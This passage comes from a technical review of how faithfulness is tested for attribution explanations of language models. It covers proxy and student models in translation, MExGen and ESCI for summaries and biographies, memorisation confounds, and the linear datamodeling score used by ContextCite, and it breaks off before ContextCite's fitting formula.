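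The methods rank in the same order in every row. The order was also the same for larger values of $k$, and when the translation model wrote freely instead of following a human translation. Raising $k$ above 2 improved the perplexity only a little for prediction difference, gradient length and attention.

The alignment error rate (AER) ranked the explanation methods in the same order as the proxy test on two of three test sets, but on the large Chinese–English task attention had a lower AER than gradient length (42.1 against 49.3). Li and colleagues find this reasonable because the two tests measure different things. The proxy test also covers target words that annotators linked to nothing, and it includes prefix words. But the disagreement alone can't show which test ranks attention correctly.

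### Regularities that the first model never used

The proxy can use the selected words differently from the translation model. With a perfect proxy, the minimum in the formula is the conditional entropy of the choice given the selected words, which measures how well those words predict the choice for any reason. Suppose a model translates the German "Schloss" as "castle" rather than "lock" because the sentence mentions a king, but an attribution method selects "Schloss" and "garden". If castles often appear with gardens in the training data, the proxy learns to predict "castle" from "garden", and the wrong explanation gets a good score.

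An explanation also gives the proxy information that the translation model had to compute, because the attribution method scores the words after the model has produced the output word. For "baan", the method selects "job" and "zijn". This identifies the source word to translate next, so the proxy needs little more than a dictionary to predict "baan". The score therefore favours methods that point to the word being translated, much as a word aligner does.

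In an extreme case, the selected words could work as a code. An explanation method might always select "The" when the original model is about to write "zijn" and "job" when it is about to write "haar". The proxy would learn the code and predict the pronoun perfectly, even if neither word had affected the original model's choice. No standard method is designed to do this, but the test couldn't detect it if one did.

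Li and colleagues tried to explain why prediction difference did best by counting the distinct "rules" (combinations of selected words and a resulting choice) that each method produced. On the small German–English task, prediction difference produced 1.62 million rules, 77% of which occurred only once. The dot product of gradient and embedding produced 2.62 million, 90% of which occurred only once. A proxy learns recurring rules more easily, so this probably explains part of the difference in performance. It also means a method can score well by being regular. If a model's real reasons vary a lot from sentence to sentence, a faithful explanation will give the proxy less to learn from than a regular but inaccurate one.

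The study has no random baseline, so it isn't clear whether a perplexity of 119.5 is better than a proxy trained on randomly chosen words would reach. A proxy trained on links from a word aligner such as fast-align would be an even more useful comparison. If that proxy also reached 5.5, prediction difference's score would show that the method finds corresponding words, but nothing specific to this translation model.

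The original model's results are a useful check because it isn't trained on the selected words and so can't learn new regularities from them. It also ranked prediction difference first and the dot product last on all six tasks, which makes both results more credible. The order of the other two methods is less certain, since the original model ranked attention above gradient length on the large German and Chinese tasks. Its ranking is also less stable: in 1,000 random samples of 1% of a Chinese–English test set, it gave the same order as on the full set only 53% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the trained proxies.

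### Inserting the map into a student's attention

Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave the second model more input. They call the model being explained the teacher and the second model the student. The student receives the whole source sentence, and its attention also receives the teacher's attribution map. They expect a map that captures how the teacher connects source and target to help an untrained student translate.

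Their 2026 study compared eight kinds of map. Seven come from methods defined in the first section. The eighth, layer gradient × activation, is input × gradient calculated at the last layer of the encoder (the part that processes the source) instead of at the embeddings. The teachers were Marian, with 74 million parameters, and the multilingual model mBART, with 610 million. The students had Marian's architecture and learned from 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs. The researchers used teacher forcing to compute the maps for the human translations.

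The map $E$ enters the student's attention scores $A$ before the softmax turns them into weights. First, the researchers rescale each column of the map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. They then try four operations:

| Operation | New score | Result for $A = 2$ and $E = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $A + E$ | 2.5 |
| Multiplication | $A \odot E$ | 1.0 |
| Averaging | $(A + E)/2$ | 1.25 |
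| Replacement | $E$ | 0.5 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe multiplication as a gate, because a map score near zero suppresses a connection. But it does so only when the student's own score is positive. If two words have attention scores of 2 and −2, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. Multiplying the attention scores by map scores of 1 and 0 changes them to 2 and 0, which raises the second word's weight to 0.12.

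Multiplication still gave the best results when the researchers inserted the maps into the encoder, and averaging was almost always the worst operation. Without a map, the students scored about 26 BLEU for German, 27 for French and 41 for Arabic. These are the changes with multiplication:

| Map | Marian, German | Marian, French | Marian, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
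| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 | +12.9 | +32.6 | +32.7 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 | +25.3 | +35.9 | +33.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 | +6.2 | +15.8 | +18.9 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 | +2.7 | +10.4 | +12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 | +2.4 | +11.0 | +13.6 |
| Saliency | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 | +2.3 | +10.9 | +13.8 |
| Input × gradient | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 | +2.1 | +10.4 | +13.0 |
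| GradientSHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 | −1.2 | +5.6 | +7.6 |

Attention and value zeroing do best in every column. In the proxy test by Li and colleagues, however, attention did worse than gradient length, which is close to what this table calls saliency. The layer also matters. Moving input × gradient from the embeddings to the end of the encoder improved its results in all six columns.

The same map can help or hurt translation, depending on the operation. For mBART on German–English, attention gained 12.9 points with multiplication but lost 1.1 with addition, 1.9 with averaging and 1.4 with replacement. Value zeroing gained at least 14 points with every operation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that mBART's attention gives high scores to the last source token whatever the target word is, and they think this is why the attention map doesn't help with addition, averaging or replacement.

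### Where the map goes

The large gains appear only when the map goes into the encoder's self-attention, which relates source words to one another, even though the map relates source words to target words. Most maps made the translations worse in cross-attention, which seems a much better fit because it links the source to each target word as the student generates it. With multiplication, Marian's attention maps lowered translation quality by 0.2 points on German, 7.2 on French and 14.5 on Arabic. Replacing the student's cross-attention scores with these maps lowered quality by 27.1 points on Arabic. The best cross-attention result was a gain of 4.7 points with integrated gradients on French.

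Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps become misaligned with the student's translation. Each column belongs to a fixed word of the human translation, so if the student inserts an extra word near the beginning, every later column is off by one, which prevents the student from correcting itself. In the encoder, by contrast, the student has the entire map before it writes the first word. The researchers suggest that this early information about the future text is why the encoder gains are so large.

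### How a map gives away the translation

That explanation points to a serious problem with the test. Making the map requires the translation, and the student receives the map at test time as well as in training. For example, the German sentence "Ich habe den Brief gelesen" can be correctly translated as "I read the letter" or "I have read the letter". A map for the first has four columns, and a map for the second has five. A student that learns to count columns can pick the version in the answer key without learning anything about how the teacher translates. The high scores in the map also show roughly where the translation of each source word belongs.

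An example from the study suggests that students do pick up such information. The reference translation of the German sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" is "I thought that would be the end of it". The student without a map wrote "I thought it was finished", which is reasonable. The student with a value-zeroing map from Marian wrote "I thought this might be the end of it". Little in the source favours that wording, because the German has a participle for "ended" and no noun for "end".

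In a separate experiment, the researchers computed the maps for Marian's own translation, "I thought it was over", and trained students to reproduce Marian's output. For the same German sentence, the student with value-zeroing maps now produced exactly Marian's translation. Part of this change comes from the different training translations, and this is only one sentence, but the result is what we would expect if the maps reveal the target's wording.

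Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*. They used a simpler version of the test, in which only the highest score in each row of the map becomes 1 and the others become 0, and multiplied the student's encoder attention by the result. They also tried maps that don't explain any model. A tagging program labelled the words of the source and the human translation as nouns, verbs and so on, and the map had a 1 wherever a source word and a target word had the same label. In another version, the words had to have the same grammatical role, such as subject. These are the BLEU scores:

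| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Saliency | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Same part of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |
| Same grammatical role | 37.67 | 38.23 | 15.14 | 13.82 |

On French–English and Spanish–Italian, the part-of-speech maps beat every explanation, although they were made without any translation model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that grammatical information is valuable for translating between these languages. But the maps also reveal which kinds of words occur at which positions in the human translation, and that is enough to explain a gain. Either way, a gain of more than 10 BLEU points can't be evidence that a map describes a teacher.

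On French–English, saliency covered almost as many of the part-of-speech matches as attention (25.3% against 26.6%), yet it improved the BLEU score by only 1.2 points. Parts of speech therefore probably don't explain why attention maps are useful. Attention may be better at showing where each source word's translation belongs, which would also help a student reconstruct the reference.

### Is a relative score enough?

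In the 2026 study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They call the design an "oracle setting", in which the explanation may depend on the true translation, and describe the maps as a kind of memory for reconstructing the target. They respond that the BLEU scores indicate only the relative quality of the explanations, not how well the student models would translate in practice.

This answer is sufficient for the absolute numbers. They don't show that attribution maps can double a translator's BLEU score, because a real user doesn't have the translation needed to compute the map. For ranking the methods, the answer would be sufficient only if every map leaked the same amount of information about the target. Suppose one map improves BLEU by 20 points and another by 10, and that leaked information accounts for 16 points of the first gain and 3 of the second. Information about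 the teacher then accounts for 4 points of the first gain and 7 of the second, so ranking the maps by total gain puts them in the wrong order.

Some maps almost certainly leak more than others. Among Marian's maps, those from attention, value zeroing and layer gradient × activation had the lowest entropy, so they concentrate each target word's score on a few source words. These sharp maps locate a word's translation more precisely than blurred ones, and they also brought the largest gains. A sharp map reveals much less if it always points to the same place, and mBART's attention maps, which focus on the last source token, did poorly with three of the four operations. Both results fit the leakage explanation, but they would also fit the view that the sharper maps are more faithful.

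The researchers ran two controls. Random maps lowered the BLEU score by 2 to 3 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which link each source word to the target word at about the same position, lowered it by 3 to 4. So the gains don't come just from adding numbers to the attention scores. But neither control contains the real arrangement of the target words, so neither can show whether the gains come from knowledge of the teacher or knowledge of the answer. The part-of-speech maps are a better control for this purpose, and they did well.

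The test comes closer to measuring faithfulness when the target is the teacher's own translation, as in the "it was over" example, because the student has to reproduce what the teacher wrote. With multiplication, attention maps raised the BLEU score from 54.6 to 75.4 on German, from 53.4 to 82.9 on French and from 59.5 to 81.6 on Arabic. Value zeroing reached 74.2, 83.0 and 82.8, and GradientSHAP was again the weakest. However, the researchers computed these maps from the text that the student had to write, so the maps still leak information about the target.

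### What makes a map useful to a student

To find out why some maps help more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce the teacher's attribution map from a source sentence and its translation. For each target token, one of their measures is the overlap between the three highest-scored source tokens in the teacher's map and the three in the Attributor's. If the teacher's top three are "job", "her" and "loses" and the Attributor's are "job", "her" and "The", the overlap is 2/3.

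For Marian's maps, this overlap correlated with the students' BLEU scores at 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. A measure of whether the top three tokens were in the right order correlated at 0.74 to 0.95. The similarity of the whole distributions predicted the scores poorly, partly because value-zeroing maps were hard to reproduce in full but very useful to the students. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that a student benefits from the maps it can imitate.

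This finding makes the student test less convincing as a test of faithfulness. The Attributor produces a map from the two texts alone, without access to the teacher's internal state. If it can predict a map's top tokens, those tokens follow a regular pattern that depends mostly on the source and the translation. A good score may therefore mean that the map's form is easy for transformers to use, whether or not the map describes the teacher accurately. Li and colleagues' count of recurring rules raises the same concern about their proxies. Each correlation also rests on only eight methods, so the result can't show that being easy to imitate causes the gains.

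A fairer test would use maps from a different model as a control. The evaluator could compute mBART's map for Marian's translation and give it to a student that has to reproduce that translation. If mBART's map helps as much as Marian's own, the student is using information about the text and not about Marian.

The leak would disappear if the student received maps only during training and had to translate new sentences without them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their students still need the maps at test time, and suggest training models that learn the patterns and can then do without them. Any advantage that remained without the maps at test time would have to come from what the student had learned, although that could include regularities the teacher never used.

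Such controls would add to a test that already takes a lot of computation. Eight kinds of map and four operations require training 32 students for each language pair and teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left LIME and ReAGent out of the ranking because computing so many maps with them would have taken too long. They didn't test prediction difference either, although it did best with Li and colleagues' proxies. The design also relies on an encoder that reads the source separately, which most current large language models don't have. Li and colleagues' test would be easier to adapt to these models because the proxies need only a list of selected words and the model's next choice.

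## Testing explanations of summaries from long documents, by measurement and with users

Summaries of long reports are often hard to explain for two reasons. A commercial model may return only the summary's text, so the evaluator has no probabilities to compare before and after removing a word. The report may also have thousands of tokens, and removing them one at a time would take thousands of paid requests. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a method called MExGen, which they tested with removal curves and with users.

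### Turning a changed summary into a number

MExGen relies on scalarizers, the functions that turn a change in generated text into one number. If the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer can be the average log-probability of the original output's tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

This requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some services return only a short list of top candidates, and removing a sentence can make an original token too unlikely to appear on that list.

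If only text is available, the model writes a new output from the shortened source, and the scalarizer measures how similar this is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five scalarizers of this kind with the one based on probabilities:

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | the average log-probability above |
| Sim | cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts |
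| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two texts by their meaning in context |
| BART | how probable the original text is for a second model that reads the new text |
| SUMM | almost the same as BART, following an example in the SHAP software library |
| Log NLI | the log-odds that the two texts entail each other, according to a model trained to judge entailment |

With any of these, the simplest attribution score for a part of the source is how much $S$ falls when the evaluator removes that part.

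The scalarizers can disagree when the model paraphrases. Suppose a summary reads "The firm laid off 400 people". Without the article's third sentence, the model writes "The company cut 400 jobs", and without the seventh, it writes "The firm laid off some people". Say that removing the third sentence lowers the probability of "firm" from 0.5 to 0.1 and that of "laid" from 0.5 to 0.05, while removing the seventh lowers "400" from 0.9 to 0.1. The other words keep their probabilities. A similarity measure that gives identical texts a 1 might give the paraphrase 0.95 and the vaguer summary 0.80. The two sentences then have these scores:

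| Removed sentence | New summary | Score with Log Prob | Score with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | The company cut 400 jobs | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Seventh | The firm laid off some people | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Log Prob ranks the third sentence first because that sentence affected the wording, while the similarity measure ranks the seventh first because it supplied the number. Both rankings are defensible, but someone checking where the facts in a summary came from needs the similarity ranking. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* warns about the same problem with log-probability, which drops sharply for the original wording when a model expresses the same idea in other words.

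Similarity measures can miss factual errors. If the original sentence is "The firm laid off 400 people", then "The firm laid off 40 people" may get a high similarity score because its wording and topic are nearly identical. An entailment check can miss the lost number in "The firm laid off some people" if it only tests whether the original entails the new sentence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues check both directions and take the geometric mean of the two probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, the mean is only 0.14.

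The text-based scalarizers also take more computation, because the model has to write a new summary for every shortened source, while Log Prob needs only one teacher-forced pass. But a model that writes a new summary can't use the original prefix to predict the missing content.

### From sentences to phrases to words

To deal with long sources, MExGen first scores whole sentences and then splits only the most important ones into smaller parts. After scoring the sentences, it rescales their scores to run from −1 to 1:

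$$\psi_i = 2\,\frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j} - 1$$

MExGen then selects the $k$ highest-scored sentences, excluding any below a threshold. With a threshold of 1/3 and raw scores between −0.1 and 0.5, a sentence needs a score of at least 0.3. MExGen uses the grammatical structure of the selected sentences to split them into phrases of at most 10 words, then scores these phrases along with the sentences it left whole. It can repeat this step to split the highest-scored phrases into words.

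Take a document of 40 sentences, each with five phrases of five words. Removing every word separately takes 1,000 requests. If the evaluator splits the top three sentences and then the top three phrases, the staged procedure takes 156:

| Stage | Parts to score | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 40 sentences | 40 |
| Phrases | 37 sentences and 15 phrases | 52 |
| Words | 37 sentences, 12 phrases and 15 words | 64 |

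That saves 844 requests. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the evaluator can also reuse the results for parts that stay whole, which leaves 70 requests.

These counts are for leave-one-out, MExGen's name for removing one part at a time. MExGen can also use C-LIME, which fits a linear model as LIME does but with far fewer perturbed inputs. By default, LIME uses thousands of perturbations regardless of the text's length, and it may remove any number of parts at once. C-LIME uses about 5 or 10 perturbations per part and removes at most two or three parts at a time. At 10 per part, the three stages take 1,560 requests, compared with 10,000 for scoring every word.

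A third option, L-SHAP, is a local version of SHAP that considers only removals near the part in question. If $N_i$ is the set of neighbouring parts and the evaluator removes at most $K$ of them together,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A \subseteq N_i,\ |A| \le K} \binom{|N_i|}{|A|}^{-1}\big[S(x_{\setminus A}) - S(x_{\setminus A \cup \{i\}})\big]$$

Suppose removing a phrase lowers the scalarizer by 0.3 when both neighbours are present, by 0.2 or 0.4 when one of them is missing, and by 0.6 when both are missing. Its L-SHAP score is 0.3/3 + 0.2/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.4.

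The main risk of working in stages is that the procedure never returns to a sentence it passed over. If two sentences both mention the 400 layoffs, removing either one may change nothing, so both score near zero and neither is split further. C-LIME can detect this when it happens to remove both together. But for the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used leave-one-out for the sentence stage to save requests, which would have missed such pairs.

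### Removal curves for summaries and answers

For summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on two news datasets, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. For question answering, they used Flan-T5-Large (770 million) and the same Llama model on SQuAD paragraphs. Each combination of model and dataset had 500 or 1,000 examples. MExGen split the news articles into sentences and phrases, and the shorter SQuAD paragraphs into sentences and words.

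The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, the standard text method in the SHAP library, which divides the source into spans of tokens. It received at least as many requests as MExGen. The researchers removed the parts with the highest score per token first and plotted the fall in the scalarizer until 20% of the tokens were gone. These are the areas under the curves, where higher is better:

| Data | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
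|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSum | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSum | Llama 3 | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3 | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

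The test used the Log Prob scalarizer for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, and SUMM for the other models, so areas from different rows aren't always comparable. Within a row, the explanation and the test used the same scalarizer.

MExGen's advantage is large for DistilBART and for Llama 3 on SQuAD, where its best version beats PartitionSHAP by about 50%. The advantage is only 7% for Flan-T5-Large and 11% for Llama 3 on XSum, and PartitionSHAP does best for Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail. The three versions of MExGen perform similarly, and plain leave-one-out beats PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the more elaborate scoring in C-LIME and L-SHAP.

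Removing only a few parts at a time seems to help. On DistilBART's XSum summaries, C-LIME clearly beat the ordinary LIME in the Captum software library when both scored the same parts with the same number of requests. But the test favours small removals because it stops at 20% of the tokens. For Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, MExGen was ahead for the first 5% of tokens and then fell behind. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP catches up because it tries larger removals when it computes its scores. The comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of each area would result from removing any 20% of the tokens.

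In another experiment, the researchers asked two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Granite 3.3 with 8 billion parameters, to explain their own summaries. They numbered the parts of the article and had the model list the most important 30% in order. These are the areas, with C-LIME for comparison:

| Model and scalarizer | XSum, C-LIME | XSum, model's own list | CNN/Daily Mail, C-LIME | CNN/Daily Mail, model's own list |
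|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3, Log Prob | 18.9 | 9.5 | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite 3.3, BART | 15.4 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, BART | 12.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 13.5 |

With Log Prob, C-LIME looks at least twice as good as Granite's own list, but with BART its advantage is only 24% on XSum and 34% on CNN/Daily Mail. DeepSeek-V3's list and leave-one-out both had an area of 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail.

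### How much the scalarizer changes

For DistilBART's XSum summaries, the C-LIME scores from BERT and Sim had a rank correlation of 0.91, and those from BART and SUMM had one of 0.95. The second correlation is so high partly because BART and SUMM both used DistilBART as their second model. Log Prob's correlations with the others were much lower, ranging from 0.43 with BART to 0.58 with BERT and Sim. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that some text-only scalarizers give explanations close to those from log-probabilities, which somewhat overstates a correlation of 0.58.

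On SQuAD, the rank correlations with Log Prob were even lower, at 0.37 to 0.39, but the cosine similarities were 0.82 to 0.86, probably because an answer depends mostly on a few words. If all scalarizers give those words large scores, the cosine similarity is high, even if they rank the many unimportant words almost at random.

An explanation usually did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the explanation. Log Prob also did well under the other measures, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it when probabilities are available. Otherwise, they find that BERT approximates it best. On DistilBART's XSum summaries, C-LIME with BERT beat PartitionSHAP when the test measured log-probability, although PartitionSHAP was explaining log-probability and C-LIME wasn't. MExGen's advantage on those summaries therefore doesn't come only from using the same measure to explain and to test.

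### What users preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran a user study with 96 people at a large technology company who work with language models and described themselves as machine-learning practitioners, and kept the answers of 88. Each participant saw news articles from a set of ten, with DistilBART's summaries. Colours in the article showed how important each passage was according to an explanation. Participants compared two explanations at a time and chose which better explained how the model had generated the summary and which they preferred.

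More users chose BERT than Log Prob on both questions. 57% thought BERT explained the summary better, 35% thought Log Prob did, and the rest saw no difference. On the question of which they preferred, 64% chose BERT and 31% chose Log Prob.

Participants also rated C-LIME significantly higher than L-SHAP (p = 0.011 for explaining the summary, p = 0.007 for preference), but not significantly higher than PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57 and p = 0.18). These ratings don't match the removal test on the same model and dataset, where C-LIME and L-SHAP had nearly equal areas (13.6 and 13.8) and PartitionSHAP did much worse (9.4).

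This can happen because participants saw an article, a summary and some coloured passages, but never what the model wrote after a passage was removed. They could judge plausibility, meaning whether the coloured passages looked like a sensible basis for the summary. Experience with language models may make someone a more careful judge, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue, but it doesn't let them see which sentence changed the output. If two sentences support the summary equally well but only one changed the output, an explanation that colours the other looks just as good, and people might even prefer it if its colours are easier to read.

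Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceived fidelity and that the removal test measures fidelity more directly. Yet they conclude from participants' preference for BERT that nothing may sometimes be lost by having access only to the text. The votes support this conclusion only for how convincing the explanations are. A study could come closer to measuring faithfulness by asking participants to predict how the summary changes when a sentence is removed, then comparing their predictions with the model's output, much as Yin and Neubig did for single words.

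Among participants, 56% preferred explanations that mixed sentences and phrases and 44% preferred whole sentences, which isn't a significant difference. A sentence-level explanation might have been enough for these users.

### A surrogate that scores sentences

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, uses only sentences and replaces repeated requests with training. Its method, ESCI, trains a surrogate, a smaller network that learns how well prompts and responses go together. The surrogate gives each pair an energy $E$, which should be low if the model would produce that response to that prompt. The training data are 20,000 prompts with the model's responses. For each genuine pair $(x, y)$, the surrogate also sees mismatched ones $(x', y')$, such as part of a prompt with part of another prompt's response, and the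 training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

When $\tau = 0.1$ and the energies are 0.2 for the genuine pair and 0.4 for a single mismatched pair, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Lowering the genuine pair's energy would reduce the loss further.

A second network then learns to select a small set of prompt sentences that has low energy with a given output sentence, while the remaining sentences have high energy with it. After training, it needs no further requests to the model. The version of LIME in the study made 1,000 requests for each prompt of about 15 sentences, so ESCI, which trains on 20,000 examples, needs fewer requests overall once there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

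Like the proxy models for translation, the surrogate can learn regularities that the original model never used. If birth dates in prompts usually go with birth dates in responses, the surrogate will connect them whether or not the original model took a given date from the prompt. ESCI therefore needs to be tested with the original model.

The researchers used WikiBio for this test, but turned the facts about each person into separate sentences such as "The debutyear is 1993". They instructed the model to write a biography from these facts alone. ESCI or another method selected the sentences behind one sentence of the biography. The model then wrote one new biography from the selected sentences and another from the remaining ones. An entailment model judged whether each new biography entailed the original sentence. If $z_{\text{ent}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$ are its raw scores for entailment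 and contradiction, the result is

$$F = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}} + e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

A good selection has a high $F$ when the model sees only the selected sentences and a low $F$ when it sees only the others. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion:

| Selection | Llama, only selected | Llama, selected removed | Gap | Gemma, only selected | Gemma, selected removed | Gap |
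|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.839 | 0.589 | 0.250 |
| String matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.782 | 0.602 | 0.180 |
| Model's own selection | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.714 | 0.425 | 0.289 |
| Random baseline | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | 0.531 | 0.814 | −0.283 |

ESCI comes close to LIME without making new requests for each prompt. The paper also claims that ESCI beats the models' own selections, but this is true only for Llama. Gemma's own selection has the largest gap in the table.

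The ranking depends heavily on the judge. For Llama, string matching, which looks for shared names, dates and other words, has a smaller gap than ESCI when entailment is the judge. When the researchers instead measured the log-probability of the original sentence, string matching had a gap of 0.725 and ESCI 0.124. They regard entailment as the better judge because it accepts paraphrases.

### Content the model can write from memory

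After the researchers removed ESCI's selection, Llama's new biographies still had an average entailment score of 0.512. The other methods did not bring the score close to zero either. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on text about a person can write plausible statements about them without the evidence.

A removal test measures whether the model needed a sentence to produce the content. A model can use a sentence it doesn't need, so the test may show only a small effect even when the explanation is right. Suppose a model writes where a famous physicist was born, and the prompt contains that fact. The entailment score is 0.95 with the fact and only falls to 0.90 without it, because the model can produce the birthplace from its training data. For an invented physicist, the score might fall from 0.95 to 0.05. The model may have copied the birthplace from the prompt in both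 cases, but the measured effect is 0.05 for the famous physicist and 0.90 for the invented one.

Memory also makes explanation methods harder to tell apart. If the correct sentence has an effect of only 0.05, a method that finds that sentence can score only slightly higher than one that misses it. The datasets in the MExGen study could have the same problem, since SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia and the summaries are of published news, which Xu and Durrett's results suggest models can memorise.

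However, the biography experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining score came from memory, because it had no separate control, such as biographies of invented people. The prompts also repeat information. One prompt about the baseball player Craig Paquette gives his name in two sentences, so removing one of those sentences still leaves it in the prompt.

The entailment score itself is another possible cause. Its formula leaves out the judging model's third verdict, neutral, which is for texts that neither entail nor contradict a statement. Suppose a new biography doesn't mention the birthplace, and the raw scores are 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 6 for neutral. With all three verdicts, the probability of entailment is below 0.01. Without neutral, it is 0.73, so the biography is scored as probably stating a birthplace it doesn't mention.

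The researchers selected every sentence with a positive attribution score, and attention weights are always positive, so attention and attention rollout probably selected all the facts. Removing their selections would then leave Gemma with none. Yet Gemma's new text had an entailment score of 0.859 for both methods, well above the 0.572 after the removal of ESCI's smaller selection. A vague text that contradicts nothing could explain why the score was higher with less evidence, which memory can't easily explain.

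Errors in the original biography cause the opposite problem. The prompt about Paquette gives his birth year as 1969, but Llama wrote 1968. If a new biography has the correct year, it contradicts the original sentence, and the test counts this as lost content.

An evaluator can test whether the model took a fact from the prompt or from memory by changing the fact instead of removing it. Suppose the prompt's birth year for Paquette is changed from 1969 to 1971. If the new biography gives 1971, the model almost certainly took the year from the prompt. If it still gives 1969, the model probably relied on memory. Running the same test on invented people would show how far the removal scores fall when the model has nothing to remember.

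## Predicting what happens when random passages are removed

Most removal tests depend on which words or sentences an explanation ranks highest. But if the scores measure influence, they should also predict what happens when any other part of the source is removed. An evaluator can check this by removing random sets of sentences, using the scores to predict the probability of the original output each time, and comparing the predictions with the model's actual probabilities.

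### The linear datamodeling score

To make a prediction, the evaluator adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these totals and the measured probabilities. With $v_i^{(j)} = 1$ if sentence $i$ stays in removal $j$ and 0 if it goes,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\log p(y \mid x_{v^{(j)}})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_i s_i\, v_i^{(j)}\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

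Here $m$ is the number of removals and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares only ranks. Probabilities and log-probabilities therefore give the same result.

Suppose an explanation gives the four sentences of a short text scores of 3.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. These are the results of five removals:

| Sentences kept | Total score | Measured log-probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Difference |
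|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.5 | −2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.2 | −5.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | −4.6 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.2 | −7.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −9.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With $d_j$ for the differences, and no tied ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Evaluators often report a second number, the top-$k$ log-probability drop, which is comprehensiveness measured in log-probabilities, with whole passages removed. If the log-probability of the output is −1.5 for the full text and −5.5 without sentence 1, the top-ranked sentence, the top-1 drop is 4.0. Another explanation that swaps the scores of sentences 2 and 4 still ranks sentence 1 first, so its top-1 drop is also 4.0, but its LDS on the same five removals is only 0.2.

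Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither number, so a method can't improve its result just by giving higher scores overall, whereas it can in the soft test without Huang and Chan's correction.

### ContextCite: fitting scores to removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used both measures to evaluate an attribution method that starts from random removals itself. ContextCite removes each sentence with a probability of one half, computes the probability $p_j$ of the original response from what is left, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then looks for the scores whose totals best match the results:

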